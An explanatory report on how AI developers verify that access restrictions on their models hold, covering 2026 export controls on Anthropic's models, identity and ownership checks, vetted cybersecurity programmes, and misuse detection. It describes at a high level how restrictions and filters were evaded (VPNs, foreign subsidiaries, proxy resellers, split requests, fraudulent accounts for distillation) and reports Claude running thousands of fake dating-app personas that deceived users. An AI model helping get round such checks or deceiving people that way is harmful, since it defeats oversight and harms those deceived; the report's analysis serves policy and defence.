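# Verifying that access restrictions on AI models hold downstream

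## What access restrictions promise and what it means for them to hold

An access restriction on an AI model is a rule about who may use the model, from where, for what, or with which safeguards removed. Governments impose some of these rules, but the developer, the company that trained the model, sets most of them in its terms of service. Verifying a restriction means checking whether it actually keeps out the people it bars. The developer often has trouble checking this because many users reach the model through someone else, such as a cloud platform that sells access, a software company that has built the model into its own product, a contractor, or a reseller.

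The problem became public in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, a US developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control letter from the US Commerce Department. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive suspended access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It switched both models off for everyone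 because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Two weeks later, Commerce restored access for some users. Its letter of 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex "and their foreign national employees". These were over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported bypass, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Access returned from 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms to follow.

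The exemption of 26 June let Anthropic check whether a customer was listed in an annex instead of whether each user was a foreign national, which it could not determine. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export rules, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and that the term also includes organisations incorporated elsewhere. An ordinary login doesn't show a person's citizenship or residency status. Checking the annex only requires comparing names, and because the exemption also covered foreign employees, nobody had to check which staff were foreign nationals. The total switch-off was a cruder way to avoid checking nationality, since it blocked everyone, and anyone can confirm that a model is off by sending it a request.

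### Models, weights and remote access

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its weights are the many billions of numbers that training has set. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes them as what allows anyone with enough computing power to run their own copy of the model. Most users never have a copy. Their software sends a request (the prompt) through an interface, called an API, to a machine that someone else runs. The software gets an answer back, but the weights stay on that machine.

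A rule about weights and a rule about access therefore apply to different people. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on the weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign staff but not to Fable's ordinary users. A rule about access can't restrict someone who holds a stolen copy of the weights, because that person needs no login that the developer could refuse and leaves no log that it could read. The Commerce letter treated remote access as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that interpretation novel, and one of Anthropic's customers challenged it in court.

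### What a restriction can limit

Restrictions differ in the fact that somebody has to establish before letting a request through.

| What the rule limits | Example | What somebody has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The June 2026 order against foreign nationals | The citizenship or residence status of each user |
| Place | Anthropic's list of unsupported regions | Where the user is |
| Owner | Anthropic's bar on firms with majority owners from those regions | Who holds the shares, through every company in between |
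| Purpose | Limits on using Fable 5 for cyberattacks | What the user means to do with the answer |
| Safeguards removed | Mythos 5, for selected partners | Whether the customer has approval, and whether anyone else is using its access |
| Possession of the weights | A January 2025 US export rule on model weights, which the government rescinded that May | Where every copy is |

In practice, providers soon combine these kinds of restriction. Anthropic began with a rule about location. In September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that companies from barred regions, including China, were still gaining access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in permitted countries, which the location rule did not exclude. Anthropic responded by adding a rule about ownership, which applies wherever the company operates.

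Purpose is even harder to verify, because a request to find the security holes in a piece of code reads the same whether a defender or an attacker wrote it. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 judge the text of a request, and they block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably innocent. They thus replace a rule about intention with a rule about wording, which can at least be seen. As a result, some legitimate customers are refused, and a user who finds innocent wording for a harmful aim can still get through. The June switch-off made a similar substitution. Anthropic could not see users' nationality, so it blocked every request for Fable or Mythos, which shut out all Americans as well as foreigners.

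When a developer removes safeguards for approved customers, it must also keep others from using that access, which is harder than approving the customers. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists the Mythos models as having limited availability on Microsoft's cloud and directs their customers to sign in with tokens from Microsoft's identity system, which typically expire after an hour. Customers using other Claude models may instead use an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Short-lived tokens reduce the opportunity for casual sharing, but they don't stop an approved customer from passing on the model's answers.

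### One request, from the user to the developer

Suppose an engineer at a manufacturing firm asks a question in a code-review tool. The small software company that sells the tool is an integrator, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product. The tool adds its own instructions to the question and sends both to Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, sells access to models from several developers. Bedrock runs the model and returns the answer through the tool.

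The engineer knows every fact a restriction could depend on (nationality, location, employer and purpose) but may well not know which model is answering. The integrator has an email address, the text of the question and probably a means of payment, but ordinarily has no reason to ask about citizenship. To AWS, the engineer appears only as text in a request made under the integrator's account. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the account holder is responsible for whatever its end users type. If AWS suspects a violation, it writes to the email address on the account and may suspend access if no one replies.

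How much Anthropic can see at the end of this route has changed twice. Before Fable 5, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, developers had no access to the accounts in which AWS ran their models, and AWS did not share prompts with them. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers of the new models had to agree to send their prompts and the models' outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them. By November, AWS's *Data retention* said that AWS keeps the text inside its own systems for up to 30 days, may review it there, and shares none of it with the developer. Some large customers can get an exemption from the retention. Responsibility for looking for misuse therefore moved to the developer and then away from it within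 about five months, on one platform and for one model, so any claim about what a developer can see needs a date.

Other platforms divide the work differently. Google Cloud keeps logs of every prompt and response for the Fable and Mythos models for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developers run automated checks on the logs. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic. Customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms also answer questions about their company and intended use before switching on Fable 5. At Microsoft, Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts, while Microsoft manages customers' sign-in and payment.

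On all three platforms the account belongs to the integrator, so the cloud provider does not see the engineer's identity. The June order therefore reached far beyond people who log in to Anthropic directly. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned client companies that compliance could extend to API calls inside internal tools, to autonomous agents, and to any system that routes data to the models, if foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could use them even indirectly. Some of those systems move to the newest model automatically, so a company might have been sending requests to Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it. Even if Anthropic had been able to check passports on its own website that evening, it could not have identified the people using its models through these systems.

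### Design, operating and outcome evidence

Three kinds of evidence, of quite different strengths, can support a developer's claim that its restriction holds. Design evidence, such as a written rule, a sign-up form or a clause in the contract with the cloud platform, shows that a control exists and would work if everyone followed it. Operating evidence, such as completed checks, refusals and closed accounts, shows that the control ran over a stated period. Outcome evidence shows that the barred users did not get in.

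A rule such as "no customers majority-owned from country X", a simplified form of what Anthropic adopted in 2025, takes some care to design. Suppose a company in X owns 60 per cent of a holding company abroad, which owns 80 per cent of the customer. If the two stakes are multiplied, X's share of the customer is 48 per cent and the customer passes. If control is traced through each link, the customer fails, because the company in X controls the holding company, which controls the customer. A bare percentage would not settle which method applies. Anthropic's actual wording would probably exclude the customer, because it bars firms whose ownership subjects them to control from a barred region, and gives direct or indirect ownership above 50 per cent as one case of this. Good design evidence would specify how ownership is calculated, which documents a customer must produce, how the rule handles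 shares that change hands after sign-up, and who applies it to customers that buy through a cloud platform.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 firms apply over six months, and that staff complete the ownership check on every one and correctly turn away 120. This is excellent evidence that the control is operating. But if another 10 barred firms got in, the leak rate (the share of barred applicants who got in) is 10 out of 130, or about 8 per cent. If another 480 got in, it is 480 out of 600, or 80 per cent. The developer's files look the same in both cases, because they list barred firms that hid their owners successfully as having passed.

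To get outcome evidence, someone would have to investigate the owners of a random sample of accepted customers, going well beyond the papers those customers supplied, or have authorised testers apply with a disguised owner and count how many get in. The integrators' customers would need the same checks if the rule is meant to cover them. There is little public evidence on how well the real rule works. Anthropic's announcement gives the rule and the reasons for it, but no figures for checks, refusals or closures. The only outcome evidence in it is unfavourable, as Anthropic admits that its earlier rule, based on location, had let subsidiaries through.

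Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". That figure gives some idea of how much business the rule was supposed to remove, but it cannot show that the business went away, because a customer that returns behind a nominee owner appears in the accounts as a new sale.

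All of these restrictions are hard to verify mainly because a successful evader looks like an ordinary customer. A firm with a hidden owner, for example, can have a clean registration, pay its bills, and ask the model to fix its code, as thousands of permitted firms do. There may be nothing unusual in its traffic. A report of no detected breaches may therefore mean either that there were none or that the checks cannot detect them.

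How much evidence a compliance report of no violations provides depends on the probability, *d*, that the developer detects any given breach. Assuming for simplicity that each breach is detected or missed independently of the others, the probability that the developer detects none of *n* breaches is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* is 1 per cent, the developer would miss all of fifty breaches about 60 per cent of the time, so a report of no violations is almost no evidence of compliance. If *d* is 50 per cent, the developer would miss all of just five breaches only about 3 per cent of the time, so the same report is fairly strong evidence.

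The formula understates the problem because real evaders choose their route. Those who know that a developer checks company registers will make sure they look respectable there. The evaders who get caught are disproportionately careless, so they are a poor guide to the rest. Nobody can calculate *d* from logs of real traffic either, because missed breaches aren't marked in them. To estimate it, testers have to send a known number of violations through the same checks as everyone else's requests, and even then they try only the methods they have thought of.

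## Checking who the customer is

A company that sells access to an AI model can start screening out barred users at sign-up, by refusing to open an account until it knows who the customer is. Banks have long had to run these know-your-customer (KYC) checks, because the law punishes them if they move money for criminals or people under sanctions. Since 2025, AI developers have been copying parts of KYC.

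### How a bank checks a customer

When a trading company applies for an account, the bank asks for its legal name, address and registration number, and for the names of the people who run it. The bank verifies the answers against independent sources, such as a company register or a passport. It then identifies the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, which can mean tracing ownership through holding companies in several countries. Banks in the United States generally ask about anyone who holds 25 per cent or more. The bank then screens all these names against sanctions lists and assigns the customer to a risk tier. It will probably ask a bakery for little more, but it may ask a firm that moves money for other people to explain where the money comes from. The bank repeats its checks on a schedule or when something changes, such as the owner or the pattern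 of payments.

A bank has to identify a customer's owners before screening them, because it can only screen the names it has found. If a sanctioned owner has put the shares in a cousin's name and the bank looks no further than the cousin, the sanctions search finds no match and the file looks complete.

Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks with Anthropic's vetting of security professionals. The comparison works for identification, since neither a bank nor Anthropic lets these customers stay anonymous, and for the extra scrutiny of high-risk customers. It fits less well for due diligence, in which a bank learns what is normal for a customer so that it can spot abnormal activity. Anthropic's filters, which Helton treats as the equivalent, block a request because of its content, even if the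 customer sends similar requests every day.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI introduced Verified Organization status in April 2025 as a condition for using its most advanced models through the API. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an applicant needed a government-issued ID from a country that OpenAI's API supports. *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* reported that the process took a few minutes and that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. This kind of check ties a person to the account but establishes little about the organisation.

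By November 2026 OpenAI was asking for more information. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* tells businesses to prepare their legal name, address, tax or registration number, intended use, official documents, and proof that the applicant may act for the company. OpenAI may compare these with registration or tax records and run what it calls "compliance or risk screening". Individuals may have to photograph an original ID and their own face, and each can verify only one account or organisation. An applicant who fails keeps any existing access. The check therefore controls access to particular models and features, and a barred company that fails it can go on using the rest unless OpenAI closes its account for another reason.

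Anthropic began asking some consumers for ID in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check for "a few use cases". Users may encounter it when they try to use certain capabilities or during what the company calls routine integrity checks. The identity-verification company Persona carries out the check. Individuals show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation does the same and also provides its legal name, address and registration number.

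Both companies therefore identify and verify some of their customers, as a bank does in its first two steps. OpenAI also mentions screening, and it occasionally re-checks existing users by asking for ID to confirm that they are eligible. The search for the beneficial owner is the step with the least public evidence. Neither company lists shareholders' names among the information a business must supply. OpenAI may look at ownership in its risk screening, and Anthropic could use the registration number to look owners up, but neither has published a method for checking ownership.

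Both companies accept a driving licence as proof of identity, but a licence usually doesn't show citizenship. Even if Anthropic had verified every user this way, it would not have known from the checks whom the June 2026 directive covered.

### The ownership rule and two ways around it

The missing step matters most for Anthropic, because its September 2025 rule depends on ownership, both in its general wording about control and in its 50 per cent threshold. Anthropic argued that a company under Chinese control may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services if the government demands it, wherever the company operates and whatever its staff would prefer. Such a company's subsidiaries could also use Claude to build products for the military, or train other models on Claude's outputs (distillation). On this reasoning, a subsidiary with no record of misuse is still a risk, so checking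 how a customer behaves can't replace finding out who owns it.

Anthropic's 50 per cent ownership threshold is twice what a US bank would generally use. If a Chinese company holds 40 per cent of a customer and nobody else holds more than 5, it may well control the customer in practice without meeting the threshold. Anthropic would then have to rely on the rule's general wording about control, and somebody would have to check voting rights and board seats. The percentage test also counts only shares that companies own, so a firm owned by an individual in Shanghai is covered only by the general wording, if at all.

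In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that staff at two of China's best-known technology companies were using Claude. The newspaper's sources, as summarised in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, said that Ant Financial, a payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did not provide access itself, but five of its employees said it had begun that year to reimburse engineers for personal Claude subscriptions. The engineers connected through VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Some companies also used foreign subsidiaries with accounts on cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). These practices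 reportedly broke Anthropic's terms of service but no US or Chinese law.

A full bank-style check, which includes asking who owns the customer, would probably have stopped Ant. A subsidiary in Singapore can pass identification and verification without lying, because it can have a genuine registration, a real office and a director with a valid passport. If Anthropic had asked who owned the company, a truthful answer would have given it enough reason to refuse, and it could easily have disproved a false one because Ant is so prominent.

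The same check would have done little about ByteDance. An engineer who buys a personal subscription is an individual customer, and an ID check would confirm that the engineer is a real person. The application doesn't mention the employer, and the expense claim appears only in ByteDance's own records. An ownership rule doesn't apply, because no company is the customer. The location rule does apply, but engineers use a VPN to get around it. Anthropic has reportedly responded by watching for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and by acting against "transfer stations", services that relay requests through accounts abroad.

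The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic, in its reply to the newspaper, said it prohibits anyone from using Claude in China or helping others to do so. Anthropic called itself the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries elsewhere, and said that it and its partners use constantly changing detection systems to find and ban violators. In the reply as reported, Anthropic didn't dispute the reports about Ant and ByteDance or say how many accounts it had found or closed. Competitors without such a rule can't be reported for failing to enforce it.

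### Vetted access to the riskiest abilities

Developers give fewer people access to the most dangerous abilities and ask those people more questions. The idea predates the current models. *Structured access* (2022) describes a hypothetical developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could vet users and turn away anyone who planned to use the model for diagnosis, rather than remove medical text from the training data.

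Anthropic's first large programme of this kind was Project Glasswing, which opened in April 2026 and gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, for defensive security work. *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners. Three are the big cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), and four make hardware (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA). The others are two security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic admitted more than 40 further organisations at the start. The Free Press Journal reported that it added about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries including India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They included operators of power, water, healthcare and telecommunications systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported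 that Anthropic had also recently admitted ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

It is easy to confirm that a company like Apple exists. Anthropic described the new partners as organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it successfully, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to help them first, but it is little evidence that each of their employees and contractors can be trusted with the model, and unauthorised people did use Mythos Preview.

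Both companies now run programmes that take applications, and members get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program, which it divided into three tiers in October 2026. OpenAI's is Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, which has two tiers. In the table, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of a weakness.

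| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default cap on an organisation's users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids | 25 users |
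| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Standard safeguards stay on for the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | The GPT-6 Cyber model needs separate approval |

The evidence Anthropic requests for Red Team Access is much better suited to the question than a passport. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can offer a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, and warns that a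 LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough.

Evidence that takes a year or more of visible work to build is hard to fake, but it mostly establishes the customer's competence and line of business. A competent firm can still misuse the model or employ someone who does. Other parts of the application rest on the customer's word. For example, organisations applying for Red Team Access declare that they run background checks on staff and control the devices staff use.

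The programmes also contain something like a bank's risk tier. In October Anthropic listed the reasons it might turn an organisation down, including a main business outside defence, an identity it can't confirm, and a legal environment in which somebody could divert the model or compel access to it. Anthropic is also more cautious when an applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen security more broadly, and warns that no purchase or contract guarantees approval.

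### What a passed check establishes

Passing any of these checks shows that somebody presented a credential the company accepted that day, but not who uses the account afterwards. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity proofing, which connects a person to an account, from the separate control needed to protect each later login.

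For individual Daybreak members, that other control is a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another machine. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to register one. Members who later switch off the required protection can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. A thief who has tricked a member into revealing a password cannot log in without the device. A member who wants to share access can still lend someone the device or type somebody else's questions.

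The gap is wider in an organisation, because the identity check covers the person who applies, and the organisation's administrators then decide who else gets access. Anthropic's caps on the two higher tiers limit how far access can spread. On its API platform, every administrator counts towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds it loses its special access everywhere until it is back under. Organisations in those tiers must also turn off API keys, which are easy to share, and those with Defense Access must do so by 15 December 2026. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access switches on automatically for every user, so one successful application can loosen the safeguards for people Anthropic has never checked.

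Neither company lets members pass on their access freely. OpenAI forbids resale and any use of Daybreak for outside customers, whom it directs to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work and does not yet approve any product in which the customer can prompt the model. Members agree to these terms, but an identity check at the start can't show whether they keep them.

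OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the vetting measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside the company's other safeguards. OpenAI also had to correct a technical error in its verification. It removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts involved and asked their owners to apply again, but did not say how many there were. The error suggests that some people were approved without being properly checked.

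### Tying risky subjects to verified users

Current programmes cover particular professions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) had already proposed a general version. The dilemma is that whether a request is harmless can depend on who sends it. Anthropic's filters face this problem with code, and it also arises in biology, where a question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise is harmless from a vaccine researcher but may not be from someone else. An attacker can also split a request that the model would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking ones.

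Under the proposal, experts divide a field into categories by risk and attach a credential to each. In Wybitul's illustration from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. While the model writes its answer, a classifier identifies the answer's category, and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If the user lacks it, the system refuses and names the missing credential. When the classifier is unsure, the system might let the model answer but keep fuller logs and run an extra safety review before the user sees the answer.

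Wybitul argues that this is a strict improvement wherever the developer currently refuses everyone, because legitimate users gain a way to get an answer and lose nothing. That is true for those users, but safety stays the same only if almost no one with bad intentions gets the credential, since anyone who does will receive answers that the developer used to refuse everyone. Wybitul replies that developers can make the credential strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of people with bad intentions. However, stricter credentials also exclude more legitimate users, which reduces the improvement.

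The case is harder where the developer currently answers everyone, because there the proposal adds work for legitimate users. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5 per cent that one existing set of filters refuses by mistake. But a share of all queries is a poor measure of the burden, because the same people bear it every time. It could affect most of a virologist's working day. The estimate also covers only biology. The share would probably be far higher in cybersecurity, because writing and reviewing code makes up so much of what people do with these models.

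Wybitul's preferred design for the classifier would train the model so that its knowledge of each risky subject sits in a separate module, and the system could detect when that module switches on. A user who prevented the module from switching on would also lose the knowledge inside it. Wybitul describes this design as entirely theoretical. The practical alternative is a separate filter of the kind developers already use. Such filters are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference.

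Even with a perfect classifier, a biosafety certificate shows that someone has permission to handle dangerous organisms, but not what they intend to do. Wybitul claims less for the cheaper ID check, which is mainly meant to deter people and leave a trail for investigators. Those claims are easier to defend because they don't require the check to reveal intent, but they do require that the person who passed it is the one making the requests.

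### Errors when everyone has to pass

Small error rates matter a great deal when a service checks everyone and not just security professionals. Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are barred. Its check catches 95 per cent of the barred applicants and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the rest. It stops 950 barred applicants and misses 50, a leak rate of 5 per cent, but it also turns away 9,990 legitimate applicants. About 91 per cent of the 10,940 people it rejects are entitled to an account.

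Catching more barred applicants would barely change that last figure. Even if the check caught all 1,000, legitimate users would still make up 91 per cent of the rejections, because they far outnumber barred applicants. To reject equal numbers of each, the service would have to cut the share of legitimate users it rejects from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

Letting applicants try again helps some of the 9,990, but it also helps evaders. If a barred applicant can keep returning with a new identity, and each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the applicant is more likely than not to be in after 14 attempts. A limit on how many accounts one person can verify therefore matters, but it only helps if new identities are hard to get. The 50 who get through may also represent more than 50 people, because a whole workforce can use an account like the ones Ant reportedly gave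 its staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI handle appeals differently. Anthropic allows several attempts within its identity check and will review a case when they run out. OpenAI will not manually override a result or explain a particular decision, although some applicants can retry or appeal. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports getting into Anthropic's programme at once but being refused by OpenAI after passing Persona's identity check for its programme. Support had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason to refuse, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did or whether the refusal was an error.

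### Cost, privacy and exclusion

For the basic check, the objection from cost is the weakest of the three. Wybitul puts a standard identity check at a one-time cost of under $2 per user, so the hypothetical service would spend less than $2 million on a million applicants. Human judgement is the expensive part. Spending half an hour on each of the 9,990 wrongly rejected applicants would take nearly 5,000 hours, almost three years of one person's work. Detailed vetting is slower still. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but in December 2026 it was warning that demand had pushed Red Team Access decisions past their target.

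Privacy is a more serious matter. When Anthropic introduced ID checks, TechRadar reported that some users worried about how their data would be handled. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Persona collects templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data and, unlike a password, can't be replaced if stolen. Anthropic replies that Persona holds the images, that its own staff look at them only when necessary, such as in an appeal, and that it does not train models on them or share them for marketing. These are sensible limits on the company and its contractor, but because Anthropic makes an exception for valid legal demands, they offer little to a user whose main fear is a government.

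A record of which questions a named customer asked may be more sensitive than the ID itself. Wybitul acknowledges the danger of surveillance and suggests that developers use tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which studies how people use a model while protecting individual privacy. Such privacy is in tension with the proposal's aim of leaving a trail for investigators, who need to know which person asked which question after an incident. A developer could restrict access to the identified records, but it would still have to keep them.

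Doing without ID checks doesn't guarantee privacy either, because a developer may try to infer who its users are instead. Unlike a passport check, this can happen without the user's knowledge. *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*, in The Decoder, describes reports of hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese lab. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it an experiment from March aimed at preventing account abuse.

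The third objection is that these checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong, especially researchers abroad. OpenAI accepts IDs only from the countries it supports, and it doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Both companies reject digital IDs, even those issued by a government. A professional certificate that is routine in one country may not exist in another. Large US companies have run into restrictions too. Reuters' *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports* (2026) reports that JPMorgan removed Claude from the models its Hong Kong employees could use because of the wording of Anthropic's terms, and that Goldman Sachs had done the same in April. Both banks gave up access to comply with the contract, while Ant's staff reportedly had access through the company intranet.

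Wybitul recommends that developers work with authorities in each region and offer manual approval to people who can't get the standard documents. Anthropic partly does this through a separate route for small testing firms and a tier for individuals, who need no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI refuses to override verification results, which leaves less room for this approach. But some of the exclusion is deliberate. Anthropic considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access, and a researcher whose government has that power can't remove the concern by providing better documents.

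## Detecting prohibited use after access is granted

Sign-up checks miss some barred customers, and approved customers can break the rules later, so the developer has to judge each account by the requests made from it. Enforcement usually has four steps: software screens each exchange as it happens, a later review searches stored records for suspicious patterns, investigators link accounts that seem to act together, and the developer warns, restricts or bans the people behind them.

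### From a single request to a ban

A classifier, which is a smaller AI system, reads the request and the model's answer and decides whether the exchange looks harmful. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and adjusting it to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other.

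A classifier that judges one exchange at a time also misses harm that only becomes visible across many. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play product, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Anthropic concluded that the deception could not be seen in any single exchange.

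To find cases like this, the developer needs records of many exchanges. It can search their text and metadata, such as request times and network addresses, for accounts to investigate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Such a prompt is ordinary on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Repetition alone is weak evidence, because a company testing its own product may also send thousands of near-identical prompts. A campaign can also escape notice if its requests are mixed with those of unrelated customers.

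Investigators link accounts through shared details such as a payment card, a network address or the timing of requests, and can sometimes identify the organisation behind them. Shared intermediaries can mislead investigators. Someone used one account to draft a grant application for poxvirus research, and Anthropic traced the account to a reseller that was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Treating the account as a single user would have meant blaming all of them for the application. An account's registered owner may also be innocent. In one extortion case, attackers stole an API key and used it for about three weeks against other organisations.

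Responses to suspected prohibited use range from mild to severe. AWS begins by emailing the account holder. Anthropic may demand ID if it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect that someone is using the answers to train a rival model. A customer wrongly suspected of this would get worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal. Fable 5's users, by contrast, learn that an older model is answering. A ban is also visible to the user, but it only works until they manage to open another account.

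### The disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had been distilling Claude to train their own models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. This use broke Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

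The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a programmer who uses Claude every day could easily reach, so many of them would have looked ordinary on their own. The labs obtained the accounts through proxy services, which resell access and spread the traffic over Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

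Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each of its attributions to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. For all three labs, it relied on network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used request metadata to identify specific researchers at the lab. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product roadmap, and when Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

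Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Synchronised traffic and shared payments show that accounts act together, but a proxy service could produce the same pattern for any customer. A match with a product roadmap is only suggestive, since several labs were building coding models at the time. Metadata that points to named employees is the best evidence of who was responsible, and it is more convincing when the traffic far exceeds what those employees could have needed for their own work. Together these clues make a persuasive case if the records are as Anthropic describes them, but outsiders cannot check that description because Anthropic published none of the records.

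If the account is right, the outcome is evidence that the restriction did not hold. Anthropic's staff found the accounts and identified the labs, but only after Claude had answered more than 16 million requests from companies that Anthropic bars. The labs keep those answers even after their accounts are closed. In the best case, Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before the lab had released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already collected millions of responses. The 16 million total is a minimum because it covers only the campaigns that Anthropic found.

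### How far outsiders can check the attribution

TechInformed reported that none of the three labs had responded publicly, or to media requests for comment, by the time it published. Fortune (2026) compared the accusation with Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That comparison may affect how much sympathy Anthropic gets, but it doesn't help identify who was using the accounts.

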